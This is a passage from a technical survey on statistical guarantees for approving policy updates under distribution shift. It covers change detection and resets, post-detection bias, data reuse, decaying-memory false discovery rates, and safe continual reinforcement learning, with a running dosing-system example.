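A missed change also makes later changes harder to detect, which Gafni and colleagues call endogenous confounding. Suppose a policy's cost is 0.11 for six months and 0.05 for the next six, and the detector misses the fall. Its reference average is now 0.08, so when the cost returns to 0.11, the gap is 0.03 instead of 0.06. Evidence grows with the square of the gap, so the alarm needs roughly four times as many episodes if the record is long, and may never come. Gafni and colleagues prove that under ATC the loss of evidence grows only logarithmically with the time since the last restart, because ATC would have detected a change with strong evidence.

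Mixing can also happen after a correct alarm. Suppose the harm rate jumps from 5% to 20%, the alarm comes 260 episodes later, and the operator keeps the latest 1,000 episodes for the next test. Of these, 740 predate the change, so the average harm rate across all 1,000 is 8.9%, below the 10% limit even though the current rate is 20%. The test's margin would still prevent approval here, but not if the operator used a longer record. Keeping only data from after the alarm avoids this mixture when the change was abrupt.

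Some operators use intersected confidence intervals to detect changes and reset when the intersection becomes empty. In 2017, Johari and colleagues described a commercial platform for online experiments that works this way. Howard and colleagues object that the operator goes from a very precise estimate to almost no knowledge in one step, and that the intervals just before the reset can be misleading.

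After 12,000 episodes of the dosing system with an average cost of 0.05, the formula at level 0.025 gives an interval from about 0.03 to 0.07. If the cost then jumps to 0.12, the intersection's upper limit stays at 0.07 until the intersection becomes empty about 11,600 episodes, or almost a year, later. A hundred episodes after the reset, the new interval runs from 0 to about 0.33. The reset also renews the error budget unless the operator lowers the level of the new sequence.

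Howard and colleagues recommend the intervals without intersection when the mean drifts, but those intervals track the running average, which also reacts slowly to a jump. Their criticism is therefore an objection to using an empty intersection as the trigger, but not to discarding old data after a faster detector has raised an alarm.

### Data that raised the alarm

Discarding all data from before the alarm wastes the episodes between the change and the alarm, which already come from the new regime. The operator may want to keep these episodes, but they are not an ordinary sample of that regime because the alarm depended on their outcomes.

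Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the harm rate over a month of 1,000 episodes exceeds 10%. If the true rate stays at 8%, false alarms occur in about 1% of months, and the average observed rate in those months is 10.3%. An estimate from the month of a false alarm is too high by more than two percentage points on average. The bias can also favour an unsafe candidate. If the operator designs a candidate to avoid what the old policy did in the unlucky episodes, importance sampling gives those episodes little weight, and the candidate looks safer than it is.

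*Valid Post-Detection Inference for Change Points Identified Using Trend Filtering* (2021) explains the problem as a loss of information, because finding the change uses up some of the information in the data. One remedy is to use one part of the data to find the change and the other to draw conclusions. Correcting the distribution instead can produce very wide intervals, and the paper cites a result that a common type of corrected interval has infinite expected length.

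Even the date of the change is hard to establish. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, prove that if a detector has a finite average run length, no set of dates up to the alarm can contain the true date with 95% probability in all cases. Such a detector can raise a false alarm, in which case the true date lies in the future or does not exist. Saha and Ramdas therefore aim for 95% coverage only among alarms that come after the change, and their method works with any detector.

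The method tests each possible change date at a level of 0.05 times the probability that the detector would have raised no alarm until that date if nothing had changed. With an e-detector threshold of 100,000, this probability is at least 0.88 throughout the first year, so the correction is small. The method also gives confidence sets for the size of the change under a parametric model. The operator can use these sets to decide which data to consider, but they do not certify a new policy.

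A safety test can allow for a data-dependent starting point by covering every possible start, as ATC does for its random restart times. At update 13 there are 13 possible starting months. Dividing the test's level by 13 makes the bound valid for all of them, so the operator may choose any of them after seeing the data. If the change came a month before the alarm, the test can then use 2,000 episodes, with a margin of 0.052. Using only the 1,000 episodes after the alarm, at the undivided level, gives a margin of 0.064. The candidate must be designed without the episodes used to test it, so one designed in response to the alarm needs new test data.

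### When an old regime returns

After a reset, data from an earlier regime may become useful again. In *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) study a mean that switches S times among only M values during T observations. They measure performance by the sum of the absolute errors in predicting the mean.

An average of n observations has an error of about σ/√n, so the errors over a stretch of length L add up to about σ√L, apart from a constant. A method that is given the change times but starts afresh after each change has S stretches of length T/S, for a total error of about σ√(ST). If it is also told which value has returned, it can pool all the earlier stretches with that value. This leaves M long records, one for each distinct value, and a total error of about σ√(MT). For a clinic that alternates between a winter and a summer regime for ten years, S is about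 20 and M is 2, so perfect reuse would reduce the total error by a factor of about 3.2.

Their algorithm, Exposure-Capped Reuse (ECR), is not given the dates or the values. It cuts the record into blocks with a detector like ATC's, compares each completed block with the data since the last alarm, and pools the blocks whose averages are close enough. It uses odd-numbered observations for these decisions and even-numbered ones for the estimate, which removes the selection bias but halves the data for each purpose.

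Blocks contain some data from the wrong regime because alarms come late and the detector misses brief changes. A small bias in a block does little harm in one prediction but adds up if the algorithm reuses the block thousands of times. ECR therefore caps each block's total influence. Whenever a prediction uses a block, the block's exposure rises by 1/W, where W is the number of observations in that prediction's average. The algorithm retires a block once its exposure reaches a fixed budget (4 in the main theorem). If a block contains N observations and its average is off by d, its total contribution to the error is N × d × exposure, so capping the exposure limits that contribution.

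Without the cap, the error can grow at least as fast as T^(5/8)/(ln T)^(1/4), which eventually exceeds the √T growth under perfect reuse. In one simulation, the cap increased the total error by 13.6 when the stored data were clean, but reduced it by 241 when 40% of the early stored data came from the wrong regime.

No algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from constants, than the larger of

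(σ²/Δ_min) × S ln(T/S) and σ√(MT),

where Δ_min is the smallest gap between two of the values. This lower bound holds if T is large enough relative to S, the noise and the gaps. The first term is the cost of noticing S changes. Perfect reuse is therefore within reach only if S is at most about √T, up to logarithmic factors, and ECR nearly achieves it in that case. On readings from an electronic nose that switched among three concentrations of a chemical, ECR's average error was 0.091 parts per million, compared with 0.117 for the same detector without reuse.

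The guarantee covers total estimation error, so it does not certify any single candidate. The rule for accepting old blocks is also far too lenient for a safety test. Suppose the old block has 12,000 episodes and the current one has 1,000, with costs between 0 and 1. At the thresholds in the theory, with α = 0.05, ECR accepts the old block whatever its average cost. At the much smaller thresholds in the simulations, it would still accept a difference of about 0.09, so a block with an average cost of 0.06 could pass as evidence about a regime with an average cost of 0.15.

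The separation between choosing data and testing on them also applies to safety tests, as does the warning about repeated reuse. To pool old data in the test itself, the operator must know the current regime and assume that it returns unchanged. A clinic that starts in winter and tests one month into its third winter would have 13,000 winter episodes instead of 1,000, which reduces the margin at update 25 from 0.069 to 0.019. But if this winter's cost is 0.02 higher than in earlier winters, the pooled average is too low by 0.018, almost the whole margin. The operator can avoid this bias by using old winters only to train a predictive model and correcting its predictions with new data.

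### Alarms that feed on their own response

All three accounts depend on alarms being rare when nothing changes. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested this for a detector inside a working system. Three pretrained forecasting models stayed fixed while a Kalman filter, which revises its estimates after every observation, learned to correct their forecasts. The detector monitored the filter's errors, with the null hypothesis that they are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. When the evidence against this hypothesis reached 20, which corresponds to a lifetime false-alarm probability of 5%, the system declared drift, made the filter adapt faster and reset the evidence.

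On five real data streams, including weather and electricity use, all 135 runs raised at least one alarm. If the errors had been exchangeable, at most about seven runs would have been expected to do so. Real streams may contain real changes, so Han and Qu added two controls. On independent synthetic scores, the detector raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. When they ran synthetic data without drift through the full system, each of the 60 runs raised between 33 and 42 alarms. The system's operation therefore produced errors that were not exchangeable, though the control does not show which part was responsible.

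Resetting the error budget after every alarm would have given no useful guarantee here. Nothing had changed, but the 33 alarms created 34 regimes, and with a budget of 0.05 for each, the union bound is 1.7, which is above 1. A different detector would not have helped, because when Han and Qu replayed the real streams through e-detectors with thresholds of up to 100,000, every run again raised an alarm.

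The response to the alarms also made the forecasts worse. On the weather stream, the filter's errors grew for a while, which set off an alarm. The response increased the filter's assumed rate of change up to tenfold and partly reset its covariance, which measures the uncertainty in its estimates. The added uncertainty led the filter to make larger corrections in response to the unusual data. New alarms came every five to ten steps, so the response, which was designed to fade over 50 steps, stayed near full strength. At the worst step, the squared error of one model's corrected forecasts was 12 times as high as without the detector. With the other two models, all six runs on clean data stopped because the error exceeded the experiment's limit.

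In separate tests, the covariance reset alone reproduced all six failures and the faster adaptation alone caused none in nine runs, so the reset was the main cause. When the true values arrived 96 steps late, as they might in practice, no run failed this way, but total error was still higher with the detector than without it for all three models. Even on synthetic data with real changes, the system with the detector adapted more slowly than the plain filter. The useful component was a rule that limits the effect of single outliers, but this rule has no statistical guarantee.

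The dosing detector is less exposed to the first problem because neither dependence between patients nor a harmless shift violates its null hypothesis. But the operator still has to choose a response that does little damage when an alarm is wrong. If each alarm discards all the evidence and alarms come every week, no test has more than about 250 episodes. Even at the level of a first test, the margin is then 0.086, so a candidate can pass only if its observed cost is at most 0.014, and the baseline stays in use almost indefinitely.

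## Guarantees that forget or average past errors

An operator who wants to keep updating for decades on a bounded window of data has to give up part of the lifetime bound. The operator can renew the budget or accept a weaker guarantee, for example that few recent approvals are unsafe or that the average cost over time stays below a limit. Such guarantees can hold indefinitely with tests that never become impossible to pass, but they allow some failures.

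### Counting recent approvals more heavily

In statistics, a discovery is a rejected null hypothesis. Every approval is therefore a discovery, and the approval of an unsafe candidate is a false discovery. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries. TRUST limits a share of this kind for self-modifying agents.

Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, define a version that discounts old approvals. Let A be the discounted number of approvals and U the discounted number of unsafe ones. Each new test multiplies both numbers by λ. An approval then adds 1 to A, and also adds 1 to U if the candidate is unsafe. The decaying-memory false discovery rate after test T is the expected value of

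U_T / max(A_T, 1).

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary false discovery rate.

For example, suppose the dosing system approves a safe candidate in each of its first ten months. Then the patients change, and the system approves only two more candidates, in months 20 and 21, both of which are unsafe.

| After month | Unsafe share of all approvals | Discounted share, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
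| 20 | 9% | 31% |
| 21 | 17% | 48% |
| 31 | 17% | 48% |
| 45 | 17% | 15% |

The ordinary share barely rises even though every approval since the change was unsafe, while the discounted share rises quickly. But the discounted share has fallen to 15% by month 45, although patients are still receiving the policy from month 21. The rate counts decisions regardless of how long an unsafe policy stays in service or how dangerous it is. Ramdas and colleagues let the operator give important tests more weight in the share, which helps if the operator knows beforehand which errors would be severe.

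### Alpha-death and piggybacking

Methods that control the ordinary false discovery rate track an error budget, called alpha-wealth. Each test uses some of the budget, and each approval adds to it, because more approvals allow more errors at the same proportion of errors among approvals. With a 10% target and a starting budget of 0.05, the improved rule of Ramdas and colleagues adds 0.05 for the first approval and 0.10 for each later one, and spreads each addition over the tests that follow. The example below spreads them in the proportions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, as in the schedule δ/(k(k+1)).

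If no candidate ever passes, this rule gives the same levels as a lifetime budget of 0.05, and the levels shrink towards zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this alpha-death. A long run of unsafe candidates can use up almost the whole budget, leaving even a good candidate little chance of passing.

The opposite problem is piggybacking, where early successes allow later errors. In the dosing example, the ten approvals build up a large account just before the patients change. The table shows the levels of the later tests if no further candidate passes.

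| Month | Lifetime budget of 0.05 | 10% share, no decay | 10% share, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.00038 | 0.091 | 0.073 |
| 20 | 0.00012 | 0.0050 | 0.0013 |
| 45 | 0.000024 | 0.00063 | 0.000011 |

If every candidate in months 11 to 20 were unsafe, the chance of approving at least one could reach 21% without decay and 14% with it, compared with 0.2% under the lifetime budget. Decay therefore reduces piggybacking but does not remove it. In a simulation by Ramdas and colleagues, most of the first 1,000 null hypotheses were false and most of the next 1,000 were true. Under the rule without decay, the discounted share of errors rose sharply after the switch. Decay with λ = 0.99 smoothed out most of this rise but led to slightly fewer correct discoveries.

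Decay also makes alpha-death worse (last row of the table) because the account shrinks even when the operator runs no tests. Ramdas and colleagues propose that the operator then stop testing until the discounted number of approvals, which keeps falling during the pause, is below a small tolerance, and then restart with a full account. With the tolerance of 0.1 from their simulation, the pause after ten monthly approvals would last 40 months. They also mention restarting at fixed dates, such as every calendar year, which amounts to a fresh budget for each regime.

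### A floor under the level

Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, object to pausing because no candidate can pass during the pause, however strong the evidence for it, and because there is no proof that the error rate stays under control after the restart. In anomaly detection, which tests whether each new data point is abnormal, alpha-death is the normal outcome because anomalies are rare.

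Their solution uses the decay itself. When old errors fade, the operator can afford a small new risk at every test. They slightly change the rate by adding a constant to the discounted number of approvals instead of raising it to at least 1. The level then never has to fall below

target share × constant × (1 − λ).

With a target of 10%, a constant of 1 and λ = 0.9, this floor is 0.01. In month 45, the dosing system would test at level 0.010 instead of 0.000011, and the margin on one month's data would be 0.048 instead of 0.076.

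A floor of 0.01 gives up the lifetime bound. If every candidate were unsafe, the chance of approving at least one within ten years could reach about 71%, and over a long enough time an unsafe approval would be nearly certain. In exchange, the operator gets a guarantee that unsafe approvals will remain, on average, a small share of recent approvals.

In simulated streams of 20,000 points, Rebjock and colleagues varied the share of anomalies from 0.01% to 90%. When anomalies were rare, the standard methods found almost none of them. The versions with a floor still found a substantial fraction and controlled the discounted error rate, but their ordinary error rate rose as anomalies became rarer. Using the same fixed level for every test gave a similar trade-off between missed anomalies and false alarms. The new method's advantage is that users can set the acceptable error rate in advance, without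 labelled data.

The proofs for both versions assume independent tests, but policy updates can violate this assumption. For example, consecutive monthly tests on a four-month window share three months of data. Rebjock and colleagues offer a variant for tests that depend only on recent earlier tests. It delays the error allowance regained from each approval until the dependence has ended, and it controls a ratio of expected values instead of the expected share.

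### Small losses that add up

Performance can decline steadily even with a correct error rate if the definition of an error is too lenient, as in the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues simulated. Their acceptance rule allowed each new version to lose up to 5 percentage points in sensitivity or specificity if it improved on the other measure. In each of 200 rounds, the proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between rounds. When versions were compared only with their predecessors, the rule accepted about nine updates on average, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719.

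Their remedy requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, so that small losses cannot accumulate. It also sets the test levels to keep the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window below a limit. The simulations used a window of 15 rounds and a limit of 0.2, which allows about 2.5 bad approvals over 200 rounds. A test's level becomes available again once the test has left the window, which prevents alpha-death. In the simulation of gradual decline, this rule approved about one update per run, and both measures stayed at or above 0.778.

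They also define a ratio of bad approvals to improvements, which resembles a false discovery rate. The denominator counts only versions that prove better than the last proven improvement. It does not count all approvals, because a manufacturer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other. An operator who reports a low share of unsafe approvals should take the same precaution, since many trivial updates can hide a few bad ones.

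The proofs assume that the population stays constant. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating versions whose performance rose and fell in waves, with each proposal worse on average than the version in use. When the waves coincided, the ranking of versions never changed and the error rate stayed under control. When the waves were offset, a proposal looked better at certain times, and the rule approved an average of 0.8 updates per run. At the end, specificity was 0.632, compared with 0.772 for a system that never updated. The gap averaged only 2.4 percentage points over the whole run, so most of the final loss would not show up in an average.

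Feng and colleagues conclude that a fully automatic rule cannot both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Learning how readily to approve

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, drops the assumption of a constant population and aims to limit the software's average loss over all rounds instead of an error rate. Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1. The software may also abstain, for example by leaving a case to a doctor, which counts as a fixed, known loss c. The method, learning-to-approve, must keep the average loss below c plus a chosen tolerance.

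The population may change in any way, even in response to the approvals, as long as the change is bounded. For every model the manufacturer could propose, the expected loss in the current round must differ by at most Δ from its average over the last w rounds, for every w up to some window length. With a window of one round, this is the drift limit from earlier sections, applied to prediction models. The tests also require the true outcome of every case they use. Feng therefore excludes software that predicts the effect of treatments, so the method would not apply directly to the dosing system.

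Learning-to-approve runs several approval strategies side by side. One always abstains, one approves every update immediately, one runs repeated t-tests, and another quickly shifts weight to whichever models have recently done well. The system in use is a weighted blend of these strategies. After each round, the method multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate, so strategies with higher losses count for less.

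The presence of the strategy that always abstains makes a guarantee possible. With m strategies, it starts with a weight of 1/m and loses c per round, so after T rounds its weight is e^(−ηcT)/m. The total weight of all strategies cannot be smaller than that. But the total weight shrinks whenever the blend has losses. If the blend loses L_t in round t, the total shrinks at least by the factor exp(−(1 − e^(−η)) L_t). Combining the two facts gives

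average loss ≤ ( ηc + ln(m)/T ) / ( 1 − e^(−η) ).

This classical bound needs no assumption about change, but it is loose. With ten strategies, 120 monthly rounds and an abstention cost of 0.08, the best learning rate gives a bound of 0.149, almost twice that cost.

Feng uses the drift limit to tighten the bound. The method uses only models whose upper confidence bound on recent loss is at most c plus a small margin, so their loss in the next round is very likely at most B, which is c plus the margin plus Δ. The denominator of the bound increases to (1 − e^(−ηB))/B. With a margin of 0.02 and Δ = 0.01, B is 0.11, and the bound falls to about 0.10 if one ignores sampling error. Most of the improvement comes from the drift limit, which already keeps the loss in each round below 0.11.

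The simulations had 50 rounds with 75 labelled cases each, and the bound allowed an average loss of 1.6c. Repeated t-tests did well when the population was constant but badly when an adversary changed it after every approval so that the newly approved model performed worse than abstaining. The cautious strategy that follows recent performance had the opposite results. Learning-to-approve with 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four scenarios. Over time, it abstained more often against the adversary and less often when the population was constant.

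Feng also replayed two real datasets. In ten years of intensive-care records, models predicted which patients would die in hospital, and the loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every update immediately gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, and Feng's method came close with about 0.08. In ten years of Yelp reviews, where models predicted star ratings from the text, the loss of the unchanged model rose from 0.85 to 1.15. Repeated t-tests did best and learning-to-approve was almost as good. These results show that the method performs nearly as well as the best alternative when updates are mostly beneficial. They are weaker evidence of its protection, since neither dataset contained the harmful approvals it is meant to prevent. The intensive-care records also have randomly shifted dates, which hides part of any real drift.

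### Averages with the option to abstain

*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) assumes no limit on how much the environment changes. The task is to predict the next value in a stream, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, with an interval that should miss the true value at most 5% of the time. By the two-world argument, no method can guarantee this for each bounded interval. But a single certain miss raises the average miss probability over t steps by at most 1/t, so Fang instead guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of the true miss probabilities stays at or below the target at every time.

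The method builds on adaptive conformal inference, which widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them after a hit. That rule steers the observed share of misses towards the target, but the share can exceed the target early on, and it can be lower than the true average probability by luck. Fang corrects both errors. If S_t is the number of misses so far and M_t the margin of a confidence sequence, the true probabilities add up to at most S_t + M_t. The level for the next interval is

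r + g × ( r × t − S_t − M_t − b ),

where r is the target, g a learning rate and b a buffer. If the level is zero or less, the method abstains by issuing an interval that covers every possible value. The buffer ensures that a bounded interval appears only when the allowance r × t has room for a certain miss.

With a target of 5% and δ = 0.05, the method abstains for the first 80 to 310 steps, depending on the confidence sequence. Later, at the paper's learning rate of 0.01, a level of 0.05 drops to zero after five or six misses in a row. After a year with few misses, the method therefore reacts faster than a simple check of the lifetime average.

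In 500 simulated runs with two abrupt changes, intervals at a fixed level ended with an average miss probability of about 8%. The running average exceeded 5% at some point in almost every run of adaptive conformal inference, but in no run of Fang's method. With Fang's method, the highest running average in each run had a median of 3.9%, which suggests that the intervals were wider than necessary.

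Fang's second method instead controls the average miss rate over a recent window at all times, but the window has to grow. In a window of 500 steps, a 5% target allows 25 misses, while the margins of one of the confidence sequences at the two ends of the window add up to at least 33. The method can then certify the average only by issuing at most 25 bounded intervals per window and abstaining at least 95% of the time.

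Fang's accounting assumes that abstaining never causes a miss, which is true when abstaining means giving an interval that covers everything. A medical system that abstains sends the patient to a doctor, who also makes mistakes. With a harm limit of 10%, every harmless referral would add 0.10 cases of harm to the allowance. If doctors harm 8% of the patients, each referral adds only 0.02 on average, and recovery from a bad month takes five times as long. If the change in patients has pushed the doctors' harm rate above 10%, abstaining uses up the allowance instead of restoring it. Feng's bound has the same weakness because it assumes a constant loss from abstaining. An operator who relies on abstention therefore has to monitor the fallback as closely as the policy.

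### A budget for total change

A variation budget limits the total change in the environment over the system's lifetime. This assumption falls between allowing arbitrary change and limiting the change in every month. It allows sudden jumps as long as they are rare or small enough. For example, a budget of 0.12 over ten years permits three jumps of 0.04 like the one the clinic's referrals caused.

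Such a budget is enough for an average promise. Suppose the dosing system renews its approval every month with a test on the latest four months, and a baseline that stays within the limit takes over when the test fails. A jump of 0.04 makes the data too optimistic by 0.04 in the first month, then by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 as old data leave the window. The errors add up to 0.10. In general, with a window of w months, a total change of V adds at most

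V × (w + 1)/2

to the sum of the monthly costs. For V = 0.12 and w = 4, this is 0.30, or 0.0025 per month over ten years.

The test levels do not need to shrink over time either. If each test has a level of 0.001, the probability of a wrong result in any month is at most 0.001. Since no cost exceeds 1, wrong results add at most 0.001 to the expected average cost, which is therefore at most 0.1035. The margin is 0.029 in every month, so a candidate with an observed average of up to 0.071 can pass however many updates came before. As in the earlier examples, the candidate must be independent of its test data.

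With the same figures, an average can conceal a lot of harm. At 1,000 patients a month, the excess of 0.30 corresponds to as many as 300 additional patients harmed. Almost all of them would be harmed in the four months after each jump, when the cost could reach 0.14.

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises expected reward while keeping a policy's expected total cost below a limit. In 2023, Ding and Lavaei, and separately Wei and colleagues, published algorithms for versions of this problem in which the environment changes. A bound on total violation is natural in this setting, but if the definition lets months below the limit offset months above it, the total can be zero even though the system was unsafe half the time.

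### Fewer violations without a failure bound

Two papers from 2026 use experiments to test ways of keeping agents safe in changing environments. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds a safety layer called LILAC+ to a driving agent. The layer estimates current and upcoming traffic conditions and adjusts the required distances to other cars. It further tightens these requirements if conditions seem likely to change faster than the agent can adapt. It also divides the remaining safety budget by the number of steps left and blocks actions that would use more than this share. If a budget of 4 remains for 200 steps, the limit is 0.02 per step, and it falls when the layer predicts dangerous traffic.

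The test was a simulated highway merge in which traffic density, aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. The table gives the averages over 30 runs.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 |

Fixed constraints account for most of the reduction in violations. Adapting them removed two thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by another 8%. The experiment favoured the method because the layer read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer them from its sensors. Tomashevskiy states that the safety properties require accurate estimates and forecasts, correct constraints, bounded change, and at least one safe action in every situation. The paper gives no probability that these conditions hold, so the count of 1.6 violations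 describes this simulation and does not bound failures elsewhere.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) examines a different danger, catastrophic forgetting. A neural network that adapts to new conditions often loses its skills in old ones. After being retrained all summer, the dosing policy may no longer be safe for winter patients. The paper's definition of the problem therefore requires every new policy to respect the cost limits of the current task and all earlier ones, and to perform nearly as well on each earlier task as the best policy found for it.

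The benchmarks include a simulated running robot that must stay below a speed limit while losing or regaining a leg every million steps. In another, a robot arm must do its work without tipping over a coffee mug. Even though the agent is told when the task changes and safety is required only on average, existing methods generally failed to stay within the safety constraints and retain their old skills at the same time. Methods that penalise changes to important parts of the network only partly reduced this conflict.
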